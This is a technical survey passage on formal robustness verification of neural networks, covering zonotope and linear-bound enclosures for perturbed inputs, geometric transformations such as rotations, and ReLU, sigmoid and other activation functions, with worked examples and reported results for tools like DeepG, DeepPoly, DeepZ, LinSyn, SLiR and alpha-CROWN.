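Zonotopes can keep the ball too, if we extend them. A transformer network represents each word of a text by a vector, its embedding, and its attention layers multiply these vectors with each other, so a verifier benefits from recording how they vary together. An ordinary zonotope can do this, but its noise terms range over a box. The extended version adds a group of noise terms φ = (φ₁, …, φₖ) with a joint limit:

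{c + φ₁g₁ + … + φₖgₖ + ε₁h₁ + … + εₘhₘ : ‖φ‖ₚ ≤ 1, every εⱼ in [−1, 1]}.

With p = 2, this form exactly represents an l2 ball around an embedding. The largest value of w·x over the set is w·c plus the dual norm of (w·g₁, …, w·gₖ) plus the sum of |w·hⱼ| over all j. Linear layers act directly on the centre and the vectors, and each approximation of a nonlinear operation adds ordinary noise terms. But every set of this form is centrally symmetric, so an unstable ReLU still has no best enclosure.

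Word substitutions produce a finite set of texts. If each of 20 words has 5 allowed versions, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, texts. Because the set is finite, its convex hull is a polytope, which makes it the best (smallest) polyhedron containing the set. A box is easier to store but includes more points. If a word's two versions have the embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0), the hull is a diagonal of the unit square, while the box is the whole square.

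The verifier can bound a linear function over the hull without computing the hull's inequalities, because the function attains its minimum at one of the original points. If the words vary independently, the verifier can minimize each word's contribution separately, which takes 100 evaluations, one per version of each word. If an attacker may change only three words, the verifier subtracts the three largest possible drops from the value for the original text.

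### How DeepG encloses rotated images

To rotate an image by an angle φ, software finds, for each pixel of the new image, the point in the original that moves there. This point usually lies between pixels, so the software takes a weighted average of the four around it, which is called bilinear interpolation. The weights depend on the point's position, so each new pixel value is a nonlinear function of φ. This function can have kinks where the point enters a different group of four pixels.

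The rotations of one image form a curve in the space of all images, with one point for each angle. The convex hull of such a curve is usually not a polytope, so there is usually no best polyhedron. A large enough lp ball contains the curve, but Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that it ignores the constraints that define the transformation. The smallest box around the curve has the same problem, since it lets one pixel take its value from a rotation by 5 degrees and its neighbour from a rotation by 25.

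Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, keep the angle as a variable. For each pixel their system, DeepG, computes two lines that enclose its value p(φ) over a range of angles:

w_l φ + b_l ≤ p(φ) ≤ w_u φ + b_u.

The shared φ links the pixels, much as a shared noise term does in a zonotope. But there is again no best line, because raising a lower line at one end of the range may require lowering it at the other. DeepG is designed to find the sound line with the smallest average distance from p(φ). It computes this line in three steps, which Balunović and colleagues illustrate with one pixel of a handwritten digit and angles from 0 to π/4.

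1. It fits a candidate to sampled angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program finds the line that lies on or below all five points and has the smallest average distance from them, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ. This line may still cross the curve between the samples.

2. It bounds the largest violation, which is the maximum of v(φ) = 1.07 − 0.90φ − p(φ). DeepG first computes a number K that the slope of v never exceeds in absolute value. On a range of width h with midpoint m, v is then at most v(m) + Kh/2. DeepG keeps splitting the range with the highest such bound until every bound is within a tolerance, here 0.02, of the largest value found. In the example it finds 0.08, so the violation is at most 0.10.

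3. It shifts the line down by that amount. The result, 0.97 − 0.90φ, lies on or below the pixel's value at every angle in the range.

DeepG obtains the upper line in the same way and repeats the procedure for every pixel.

The last two steps alone guarantee soundness, because they would turn any candidate into a sound bound. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) find that the first step improves precision significantly, although using more than ten samples adds little. They also show that the linear program is unnecessary. The best candidate must touch at least one sampled point, since otherwise it could move up, so their program solves a simple problem for each sample and keeps the best solution.

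### What "asymptotically optimal" means

Balunović and colleagues call their bounds asymptotically optimal. Let L be the average distance between DeepG's lower line and the pixel's true value over the range, and let L* be the smallest such distance for any sound lower line. They prove that for every δ > 0, with enough samples, the difference between L and L* is smaller than δ plus the tolerance with high probability. The shift makes the bound sound whichever angles DeepG samples, so only the optimality is probabilistic.

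The theorem compares DeepG's line only with other single lines for the same pixel and range. It doesn't establish a best abstraction. The line with the smallest average distance isn't necessarily the most useful one for the network, just as comparing areas didn't show which zonotope around the triangle was best.

In practice the bounds converge quickly. For rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling by up to 5%, Balunović and colleagues proved 54.8% of images robust with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1. Lowering the tolerance to 0.01 raised this to 96.5%, while the time to compute the bounds rose only from 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001 they reached 98.2%, but computing the bounds took 46.1 seconds.

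### DeepG against interval enclosures

In their main comparison, Balunović and colleagues tested their enclosure against one from earlier work, which propagates intervals through each operation of the transformation. They drew 100 test images from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (grey images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and discarded those that the network misclassified without any transformation. They gave both enclosures to the same verifier, DeepPoly, with the same splits of the parameter range and roughly equal running time. They also tried 100 random transformations of each image to see if any changed the label.

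| Images and transformation | Random attack succeeds | Proved robust with intervals | Proved robust with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, translation up to 2 pixels in each direction | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling up to 20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shearing up to 2% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

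The network and the verifier are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the input enclosure. Even with DeepG, about 40% of the images in the last row remain undecided, because the attack found no error and the verifier found no proof.

Part of DeepG's advantage comes from treating the whole transformation as one function. Balunović and colleagues also designed linear bounds for the individual additions and multiplications and composed them. For translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, intervals proved no image robust, the composed linear bounds 14% and DeepG 90%. Composing separate transformers thus loses precision here before the analysis reaches the network. The tool *Semantify-NN* also splits the transformation into steps, which it adds to the network as extra layers. According to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025),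 propagating bounds through such image transformations often gives loose or uninformative results.

DeepG's advantage over intervals also depends on how the network was trained. ResNet-Tiny, a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons, was trained on adversarial examples. For rotations of up to 2 degrees, DeepPoly proved 91.1% of images robust with DeepG's enclosure and 1.3% with intervals. For the larger ResNet-18, which was trained for provable robustness, it proved 82.2% and 77.8%. But ResNet-18 classified only 40.2% of unrotated images correctly, compared with 83.8% for ResNet-Tiny.

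### More lines, and moving cameras

A single line can't closely follow the value of a pixel that first brightens and then darkens. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses several lines for each bound. The lower bound is the maximum of q lines and the upper bound is the minimum of q lines, with q = 2 in the experiments. The method splits the range into q parts and fits one line to each, but requires every line to bound the samples from the whole range. It then shifts the result as DeepG does.

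The region between these bounds is always convex. As q grows, it approaches the convex hull of the pixel's curve. Where the hull has a curved edge, another line can always tighten the region, as with the disc. But because the region stays convex, extra lines can't make it follow a curve that rises and falls many times. Consistent with this, Batten and colleagues find that two lines help most when the curve has a single sharp peak or dip.

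Durand and colleagues extend the method from flat rotations to a camera that moves in front of a flat object, such as a road sign or a runway. The change of perspective involves a division, and a pixel's position jumps where the denominator is zero. The slope bound K would fail there, so they check that the denominator is zero only at angles outside the range they consider, which in their setting means at 72 degrees or more.

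They prove 76% of MNIST images robust when the camera turns sideways by up to 1 degree, but only 25% at up to 5 degrees and none at up to 10. For a network that detects whether a runway is visible, they prove 16% of images robust to camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres and 1% to rotations of up to 1 degree. These figures are lower bounds on robustness. A proof may fail because the network is fragile or because the enclosure is loose, and the enclosure becomes looser as the range of camera movement grows.

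### Errors that later layers cannot remove

Suppose the input enclosure γ(a₀) contains an image p that is outside the perturbation set and that the network misclassifies. Any sound analysis of the layers has to cover f(p), so the final enclosure includes a wrong label and the proof fails, even if every later step is exact. If the network correctly classifies every image in the enclosure, including those outside the perturbation set, an exact analysis of the layers would still succeed.

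An experiment by Batten and colleagues suggests that such images matter in practice. They ran Venus, a complete verifier, on 50 MNIST images and a small network with two hidden layers. For shearing by up to 0.2, Venus proved 20% of cases and falsified 80% with single lines, and proved 26% and falsified 74% with pairs of lines. If both runs used the same images, three images moved from "falsified" to "proved", so their counterexamples must have been images inside the looser enclosure that no allowed shear produces. A verifier that is complete for the enclosure therefore isn't complete for the original specification, and "falsified" is only reliable if the counterexample is a genuine transformed image.

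Extra points can also make later approximations worse, as when the box around the l2 ball made a stable neuron unstable. Wider pre-activation bounds require looser linear bounds, which widen the ranges in the next layer. Batten and colleagues attribute part of their results to this effect. For rotations of up to 5 degrees on the small network, pairs of lines raised the proved share only from 26% to 28%. On a convolutional network with rotations of up to 10 degrees, they raised it from 20% to 48%. Part of this difference comes from the larger angles, because the pixel curves bend more.

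### Splitting the input range

The usual remedy is to split the range of angles, enclose each part separately and run the verifier on each. If the verifier proves the claim for every part, the claim holds for the whole range. Unlike extra lines, the separate enclosures can together follow a curve that rises and falls, because a union of convex sets needn't be convex.

In exact arithmetic, if a network classifies every rotation in a closed range correctly, splitting the range into small enough parts will prove it. The scores vary continuously with the angle, so the correct score exceeds the others by at least some margin μ > 0 throughout the range. On a part of width h, a typical interval or linear analysis has an error of at most Mh, for some constant M. It therefore proves the claim on every part narrower than μ/M, provided that any tolerance, such as DeepG's, shrinks along with the parts.

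The number of parts needed depends on the type of enclosure. Where a pixel's curve is smooth, halving a part's width roughly halves the height of an interval enclosure, but it cuts the gap between the best lower and upper lines to about a quarter. On CIFAR-10 networks with rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction, Cohen and colleagues found that *FGV*, a fast tool based on intervals, proved 23% of images robust using a million parts of 0.00002 degrees for each image. Parts ten times narrower gave no improvement and took 443 seconds per image. Their own system, *Super-DeepG*, proved 65% with 20 parts of 1 degree, in 1.9 seconds per image. Rounding errors may explain why FGV stopped improving, since in exact arithmetic narrower parts should eventually help. On an MNIST network trained for FGV, the two tools proved about the same share of images robust, and FGV was much faster.

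Researchers disagree about whether to split the set of perturbed inputs or tighten its enclosure. Batten and colleagues argue for tightening, because each part needs its own call to the verifier, and the precise verifiers they prefer are slow. Super-DeepG computes bounds like DeepG's on a graphics processor and passes them to a fast incomplete verifier, so extra parts add little time. For MNIST rotations of up to ±30 degrees, it proves 86% of the 100 test images robust with ten parts, while Batten and colleagues' paired lines prove 91%. With 60 parts it proves 98%, which is every image that the network classifies correctly. Splitting was the better use of computing time for this task, at 0.40 seconds per image against a published 28.3 seconds for the paired lines, although the hardware differed.

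Splitting works well here because a rotation has only one parameter. Dividing each of d parameters into k parts gives kᵈ cases, so dividing each of the six parameters of a camera's position and orientation into ten parts gives a million. For an l∞ ball around an MNIST image, halving the range of every pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, boxes. Such a ball is already a box, so enclosing it in one adds no error. Verifiers that need to split the problem further often split on unstable neurons instead.

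## How is one enclosure of an activation function chosen among many?

Once a verifier has enclosed the perturbed inputs, it carries the enclosure through the layers. Weighted sums add no error, because zonotopes and linear bounds represent them exactly. Activation functions add error and usually have no best enclosure, so the verifier has to choose one.

### The lines that can enclose a ReLU

Let a = ReLU(z) be the output of a neuron whose pre-activation z lies between the bounds l and u. If l ≥ 0, then a = z, and if u ≤ 0, then a = 0, so neither case needs an approximation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and a linear relaxation encloses the graph of the ReLU between one line above it and one line below it.

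There is a best upper line. Any line above the graph must have a height of at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u. The lowest such line passes through both points:

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

It is sound because ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above the chord between two of its points.

There is no best lower line. For every slope λ from 0 to 1, the bound

a ≥ λz

is sound: if z is negative, then λz ≤ 0 = a, and otherwise λz ≤ z = a. Now take two slopes λ < μ. The line λz is higher for negative z, and the line μz is higher for positive z. Each enclosure therefore excludes points that the other contains, so no two slopes are comparable.

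Other lower lines are no better. A sound lower line can't pass above the origin, so if its slope is between 0 and 1, the parallel line through the origin is at least as high everywhere. Over the whole interval, a sound lower line with slope greater than 1 lies on or below a = z, and one with negative slope lies on or below a = 0.

The bounds a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z are both sound, and together with the upper line they form the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set containing the graph. A linear program over the whole network can use both lower bounds. Using both in back-substitution, the backward pass of linear bound propagation, would take too much computation, because a sum of p neurons with positive weights would have 2ᵖ possible lower bounds.

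*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) avoids this growth by giving each neuron only one lower and one upper linear bound. Its verifier, DeepPoly, also analysed the rotated images in the DeepG experiments. In one example, two ReLUs receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Each ReLU output lies in [0, 2], so intervals only show that the sum of the two outputs is at most 4. Back-substitution replaces the outputs with their upper bounds, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. These add up to x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, while the true maximum is 2.

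### DeepPoly's area rule

DeepPoly picks the slope that minimises the area between the two lines. The area under the upper line is that of a triangle with base u − l and height u, which is u(u − l)/2. The integral of λz from l to u is λ(u² − l²)/2. Subtracting it gives

area = (u − l)(u − λ(u + l))/2.

The area is a linear function of the slope λ, so its minimum is at an end of the range. If u > −l, the area falls as λ grows, and DeepPoly uses slope 1. Otherwise it uses slope 0. When u = −l, every slope gives the same area, and the choice of 0 is a convention. For l = −1 and u = 3, slope 1 gives an area of 2 and slope 0 an area of 6, while the triangle has an area of 1.5.

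Singh and colleagues prove that the bound is sound for every λ from 0 to 1, so the area rule affects only precision. CROWN, a verifier from 2018, uses the same rule for ReLU.

With slope 1, DeepPoly has to record l as the neuron's lower bound, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. This is because DeepPoly also stores an interval for each neuron, which must contain every value the neuron's two lines allow, and the line a ≥ z allows values down to l.

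Area is a rough guide to precision because it measures the average gap between the lines over the interval, while a proof depends on the gap at the input that gives the lowest computed bound. That input depends on the rest of the network.

### DeepZ's zonotope

DeepPoly's two lines have different slopes, so a zonotope can't use them. If the verifier leaves the description of z unchanged and adds one noise term for a, it encloses the graph between two parallel lines, λz and λz + h. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues derived the pair with the smallest area between them for their 2018 verifier DeepZ.

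For a slope λ between 0 and 1, the lower line λz is sound, as before. The height h must be at least the largest value of ReLU(z) − λz. This difference is convex, so it is largest at an end of the interval, where it equals −λl or (1 − λ)u. Since −λl grows with λ and (1 − λ)u shrinks, the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at

λ = u/(u − l), with h = −lu/(u − l).

The enclosure, with a new noise term ε′ in [−1, 1], is

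a = λz + h/2 + (h/2)ε′.

For z in [−1, 1] this is 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25ε′, the same enclosure as in the earlier subtraction network. The parallelogram's upper side is DeepPoly's upper line, and its area is −lu, twice that of the triangle. DeepPoly's area is never larger than the parallelogram's and equals it only when u = −l.

DeepZ minimises the area for one neuron at a time. Singh and colleagues note that a rule could instead minimise the volume of the whole output zonotope, but they consider that this would take too much computation, and such a rule couldn't treat neurons separately.

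The DeepZ evaluation used the first 100 test images of each dataset. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ and Fast-Lin, a verifier based on linear bounds, proved the same share of images robust, and DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster. AI2, the earlier zonotope verifier by Gehr and colleagues, was slower and much less precise, because it used a generic operation to merge the two cases of the ReLU.

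DeepZ also handled larger networks trained to be provably robust. On one with 88,500 hidden neurons, it proved 97% of MNIST images robust to pixel changes of up to 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. On another with 34,688 hidden neurons, the share fell from 97% at 0.1 to 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3, while the average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds. Larger perturbations make more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds a noise term that the verifier must carry through the remaining layers.

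### One neuron and three properties

A single neuron is enough to show that no slope is best for every property. Let z = x₁ + x₂ with both inputs in [−1, 1], so z ranges from l = −2 to u = 2, and let a = ReLU(z). The verifier must find lower bounds on a − z/2, a and a − z. These equal |z|/2, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), so the true minimum of each is 0.

The lower line a ≥ λz gives a − cz ≥ (λ − c)z for any number c. Since z ranges over [−2, 2], the verifier computes a lower bound of −2|λ − c|. The three properties correspond to c = 1/2, c = 0 and c = 1.

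For DeepZ, λ = 1/2 and h = 1. If x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, then

a = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε′.

In this enclosure, a − z/2 equals 0.5 + 0.5ε′, which is at least 0, but a and a − z can each be as low as −1.

| Enclosure | Lower bound on a − z/2 | Lower bound on a | Lower bound on a − z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Slope 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Slope 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Slope 1/2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
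| DeepZ zonotope | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Both lower lines, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because u = −l, each of the slopes gives an area of 4, as does the zonotope, so area can't be used to choose between the slopes here. DeepPoly would take slope 0, which is exact for a but the worst choice for a − z. For any slope, the bounds on a and a − z add up to −2, so improving one worsens the other by the same amount.

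The box has an area of 8, twice that of the zonotope, but it gives a better bound on a. A verifier that runs both analyses and keeps the better bound each time gets 0, 0 and −1.

Suppose a specification requires all three quantities to stay above −0.5. The specification holds, but no single slope is enough to prove it, because proving the bound on a requires λ < 0.25 and proving the bound on a − z requires λ > 0.75. A verifier can still prove the specification by choosing a separate slope for each bound, and some verifiers search for these slopes by numerical optimisation.

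### Sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh curves bend upwards to the left of 0 and downwards to the right. If the interval [l, u] lies on one side of 0, the chord between the curve's end points is the best bound either above or below the curve, as it is for ReLU, and any tangent is a sound bound on the opposite side of the curve. An interval that extends only slightly past 0 can still have one best line. For example, the sigmoid's chord on [−2, 0.1] lies above the whole curve. If the interval extends far enough in both directions, as [−2, 2] does, the chord crosses the curve and neither bound has a best line.

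For any interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, DeepPoly bounds the curve with two parallel lines. The lower line passes through the curve's left end point and the upper line through its right end point. Their slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u. The curve is steepest at 0 and flattens on either side, so it rises at least as fast as the lines throughout the interval and can't cross them.

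DeepZ uses the same pair of lines for such an interval. Its designers chose the enclosure with the smallest area among those that keep a within the exact range from σ(l) to σ(u). DeepZ's sigmoid enclosure therefore never gives a wider interval for a single neuron than a box does, whereas its ReLU enclosure can.

Other verifiers use different lines. According to *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), CROWN takes the tangent at the midpoint of the interval as one of its bounds, VeriNet minimises the area between each line and the curve, and DeepCert often chooses parallel lines. The paper compares VeriNet and DeepCert on 20 sigmoid networks by certified radius, the largest perturbation size for which a verifier completes its proof. VeriNet reached the larger average radius on 13 networks and DeepCert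 on 7.

### How a looser line can prove more

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the lines with the smallest area between them fail and much looser lines succeed. Two inputs range over [−1, 1], and two neurons compute s = σ(x₁ + x₂) and t = σ(x₁ − x₂), where σ is the sigmoid. The verifier has to prove that 7t − s is always positive, which is true because its minimum is 0.334, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1.

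Both neurons have the input interval [−2, 2]. The lines that enclose the smallest area have a slope of about 0.204. The upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again near z = 0.92, and the lower line is its mirror image. The looser alternative uses the tangents at the two ends, which have a slope of about 0.105 and enclose about six times as much area.

At the input with the lowest value, neuron t receives −2 and neuron s receives 0. The lower tangent touches the curve at −2, so it gives the exact value of t. The lower line with the smallest area is too low there by 0.055, and the weight of 7 turns this into an error of 0.382. The upper tangent is worse for s, but s has a weight of only −1.

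| Lines used | Error from 7t | Error from s | Computed lower bound on 7t − s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest area for both neurons | 0.382 | 0.027 | −0.075 |
| End tangents for both neurons | 0 | 0.171 | 0.164 |
| End tangent for t, smallest area for s | 0 | 0.027 | 0.307 |
| Exact functions | 0 | 0 | 0.334 |

Zhang and colleagues report −0.079 and 0.177 for the first two rows because they use rounded coefficients. They find the third row's combination by gradient descent and use it to prove the property. No rule based only on the interval [−2, 2] could find this combination, because the two neurons have the same interval but need different lines.

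The best lines for a neuron therefore depend on the weights after it and on what the other neurons receive at the worst input. For a network with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues can search for the best combination efficiently. With more hidden layers, the lines in one layer also change the intervals in the next, and the search becomes a non-convex problem that they consider impractical to solve exactly.

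The end tangents are provably the best choice when no weight after the first layer is negative and each input affects all first-layer neurons in the same direction. Every neuron then reaches its minimum at the same input, so only the values at the ends of the intervals matter, and the end tangents are exact there. Boxes give the same exact output ranges for the same reason.

Their tool, NeWise, applies this idea to all networks. If the chord crosses the curve, NeWise uses the tangents at both ends. Otherwise, it combines the chord with a tangent at one end. On 22 sigmoid networks without negative weights, its average certified radius was 2% to 96% larger than those of three other tools. Zhang and colleagues report improvements of up to 251%, but this figure is for the standard deviation of the radius across images, not the average. The restriction on the weights also hurts accuracy, since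 their networks of this kind classified only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The results were mixed for ordinary networks, which have weights of both signs. NeWise's average radius was 0.6% to 36% larger than those of DeepCert and VeriNet on all 11 convolutional networks, but 5% to 12% smaller on all 9 fully connected networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may be closer to the favourable case because their neurons share weights, but they don't test this explanation.

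### Overestimated input intervals

Every rule so far takes l and u as given, but beyond the first hidden layer they are computed from earlier approximations. A line must be sound on the whole computed interval, including the parts that no real input reaches. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *DualApp* that designers of linear bounds had overlooked the resulting loss of precision.

Suppose a sigmoid neuron only receives values in [−1, 1]. The tangent at z = 1 is a sound upper line on this interval, and its height at z = 0 is 0.534, where the curve's height is 0.5. If the verifier has only established that z lies in [−2, 2], the tangent at z = 2 has a height of 0.671 at z = 0. Looser input bounds also increase the error for ReLU. Its upper line has a height of −lu/(u − l) at z = 0, so doubling both bounds doubles the error there, even though the line is the best upper line for the computed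 interval.

Wu and colleagues measure how these errors build up in a small sigmoid network with two hidden layers. With the end tangents, the input intervals of the second hidden layer are 15% and 21% wider than the true ones, and both output intervals are 72% wider. With lines that pass through one end of the curve and touch it elsewhere, the output intervals are 67% and 49% wider. The end tangents therefore do worse here, although they did better in the example with 7t − s.

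Wu and colleagues can't compute the true interval, so their tool, DualApp, estimates it by running the network on 1,000 random inputs from the perturbation set and recording the smallest and largest value that each neuron receives. Every recorded value occurs, so the true interval contains the sampled one. Where the chord isn't already the best line, DualApp draws the tangent at an end of the sampled interval and checks whether it is sound on the whole computed interval. If it isn't, the tool uses a line that passes through an end of the curve on the computed interval and touches the curve elsewhere. Soundness doesn't depend on the samples, because the chosen line is always sound on the whole computed interval.

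In tests on sigmoid networks, DualApp increased the average certified radius by up to 71% over RobustVerifier, an older tool. The increase over VeriNet was smaller, from about 0.5% on a small fully connected network to 29% on an eight-layer convolutional one. DualApp's average radius was smaller than another tool's in only one case, by 3% compared with NeWise on another eight-layer network. DualApp is also slower because of its sampling. On a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST, it took 14.7 seconds per image, while the other tools took about 1 second.

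### Activation functions without hand-made bounds

Many recent networks use activation functions such as GELU or Swish, which is z·σ(z). An expert can derive bounding lines for each function and prove them sound, but this takes a lot of work. The auto_LiRPA library can instead break a function into simpler operations, bound each one and combine the results.

*LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) shows how imprecise it can be to enclose an activation function one operation at a time. For Swish on [−1.5, 5.5], auto_LiRPA first encloses σ(z) between two lines and then encloses the product of z and σ(z). The second step treats the two factors as partly unrelated, although z determines both. The resulting lower line is −0.15z − 0.495. At z = 5.5, this line is at −1.32, while Swish is about 5.48.

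LinSyn treats the function as a whole and needs only its formula. Like DeepG for rotated images, it fits a candidate line to sampled points with a linear program and then shifts the line until it is sound. For the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], with samples at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75, the upper line with the least area below it is 0.204z + 0.511. This line passes through two of the samples and falls below the curve between them by up to 0.016, so it must rise by at least that much. LinSyn estimates the shift with a fast local search, which may miss the largest violation, so it then checks the shifted line with dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, and raises the line in small steps until dReal confirms it is sound.

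Paulsen and Wang compared LinSyn with auto_LiRPA on convolutional networks, allowing pixel changes of up to 8/255 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, LinSyn raised the share of images proved robust from 34% to 76% for Swish and from 1% to 72% for GELU. On CIFAR-10, the share rose from 3% to 35% for Swish and from 0% to 31% for GELU. LinSyn took 796 seconds to analyze the MNIST network with Swish, compared with 15 seconds for auto_LiRPA.

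LinSyn had no such advantage on a text classifier that multiplies a sigmoid of one variable by a tanh of another, where it proved 91% of cases and auto_LiRPA proved 93%. Bounding the two factors separately loses little precision because they depend on different variables.

LinSyn has to repeat its soundness check for every new line, which makes it expensive to try many slopes. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, avoid this by computing a sound offset for any slope. For an activation function f and a slope m, the lowest sound upper line is mz + b with

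b = the maximum of f(z) − mz over [l, u].

The lower line uses the minimum instead. For sigmoid and tanh, the maximum can only occur at l, u or a point where f has slope m. A formula gives those points, so the tool, SLiR, only has to compare a few values.

If no such formula exists, SLiR works with a piecewise-linear substitute for f:

1. It approximates the curve by a chain of straight segments.
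2. It bounds how far the curve rises above each segment, using a limit on the curve's slope, and shifts the segment up by that amount. Shifting the segments down in the same way gives a lower chain.
3. For each slope m, it maximises the difference between the upper chain and mz. This difference is linear on each segment, so only the segments' end points matter.

SLiR performs the first two steps, which take the most computation, before it starts to vary the slopes. A short calculation then gives a sound line for any slope.

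An upper line is not worth trying if its slope lies outside the range of slopes on the upper edge of the curve's convex hull, because Kern and colleagues prove that another sound upper line is then at least as low everywhere on the interval. For the lower line of an unstable ReLU, the corresponding range on the lower edge is [0, 1], which gives the same family of lines as before. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the range is about 0.105 to 0.204. The end tangents have the smallest slope in this range, and the lines with the smallest area have the largest.

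SLiR starts from the lines with the smallest area and can then adjust their slopes to suit the property being verified. Kern and colleagues compared these starting lines with those of LinSyn and α-CROWN, a successor of CROWN that also optimises slopes. The table shows how many of 100 MNIST images each method proved robust to pixel changes of up to 8/255, before any optimisation. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, which is the most that any sound verifier could prove robust.

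| Activation function | α-CROWN | LinSyn | SLiR | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swish, z·σ(z) | 34 | 76 | 76 | 86 |
| GELU | 64 | 72 | 72 | 92 |
| LogLog, 1 − exp(−exp(z)) | numerical failure | 23 | 23 | 85 |
| LiSHT, z·tanh(z) | 0 | not supported | 81 | 95 |
| Mish, z·tanh(ln(1 + eᶻ)) | 0 | not supported | 63 | 92 |

SLiR and LinSyn verified the same number of images wherever both worked, unsurprisingly, since both look for lines with a small area. α-CROWN has hand-made lines for GELU, which explains why it does much better on GELU than on functions it has to decompose. On the GELU network, SLiR still verified eight more images than α-CROWN, but it took 647 seconds, compared with 7 for α-CROWN and 1,345 for LinSyn.

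Kern and colleagues also report proving up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods. This figure appears to come from the LiSHT results on MNIST, where SLiR verified 86 images after optimising its slopes and an earlier method with precomputed lines verified 11. On the CIFAR-10 network with LiSHT, neither method verified any images, although the attack found no counterexample for 56 images.

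## Can the choice be fitted to the property being proved?

The best line for a neuron depends on the property and on the later weights. Both are fixed before verification starts, so a verifier can treat the lines' slopes as variables and search for values that help prove the property.

### How α-CROWN searches for slopes

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes this search for ReLU networks. The α in α-CROWN stands for the slopes λ of the lower lines. To prove that a linear function of the outputs, such as the score for "7" minus the score for "1", is positive on the whole perturbation set, the verifier proceeds as follows.

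1. It gives every unstable neuron a starting slope, for example by DeepPoly's area rule.
2. It works backwards from the output. Where a neuron's output a has a positive coefficient, it replaces a with the lower line λz. Where the coefficient is negative, it uses the upper line, which has no free slope. At the input it has a linear function w·x + b, and both w and b depend on the slopes.
3. It minimises this function over the perturbation set. For an l∞ ball of radius ε around c, the minimum is B(λ) = w·c + b − ε‖w‖₁, where λ now stands for all the slopes together.
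4. It computes the derivative of B with respect to every slope and moves each slope a small step in the direction that raises B. Automatic differentiation, the technique used to train networks, gives all the derivatives in one pass.
5. It resets slopes below 0 to 0 and slopes above 1 to 1, and returns to step 2.

Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound line, so every B that the search computes is a sound lower bound. The verifier can stop as soon as B is positive or when time runs out, and it can keep the largest value it has found. B contains products of slopes from different layers, so the search may not find the best slopes, in which case the bound is less precise but still sound.

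In the earlier example with three properties, z ranges over [−2, 2], a = ReLU(z), and the verifier needs lower bounds on a − z/2, a and a − z. With slope λ, the lower bound on a − cz is −2|λ − c|, so its derivative is 2 when λ is below c and −2 when λ is above it. Suppose each search starts at slope 0 and multiplies the derivative by 0.05, so the slope changes by 0.1 per step. The search for a − z/2 reaches its best slope, 1/2, after five steps, and the search for a − z reaches its best slope, 1, after ten. The search for a starts at its best slope. At these slopes all three bounds are 0, which is exact. If the bounds only have to exceed −0.5, three steps are enough for a − z/2 and eight for a − z.

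The last step, clipping, is essential for soundness. For example, the true minimum of a − 1.5z is −1, at z = 2. Without clipping, the search would move to slope 1.5 and compute a bound of 0, which is false because the line 1.5z lies above the ReLU for positive z. Clipping stops the search at slope 1, which gives the correct bound of −1.

### Why one slope per neuron is enough

A linear program can use both lower bounds of an unstable neuron, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, while back-substitution uses only one line as the lower bound. For a single linear property, however, back-substitution gives an equally tight bound if that line has the right slope.

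The reason is linear programming duality. If a linear program has a minimum, one can always prove that minimum by multiplying the constraints by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them up. Let p be the multiplier of a ≥ 0 and q the multiplier of a ≥ z. Together these two constraints contribute

(p + q)a ≥ qz.

If p + q is positive, dividing by it gives a ≥ λz, where λ = q/(p + q) is between 0 and 1. The proof therefore still works with this one line in place of the two constraints. For a − z/2, equal multipliers give a ≥ z/2. For a, the constraint a ≥ 0 is enough, so the slope is 0, and for a − z, a ≥ z is enough, so the slope is 1.

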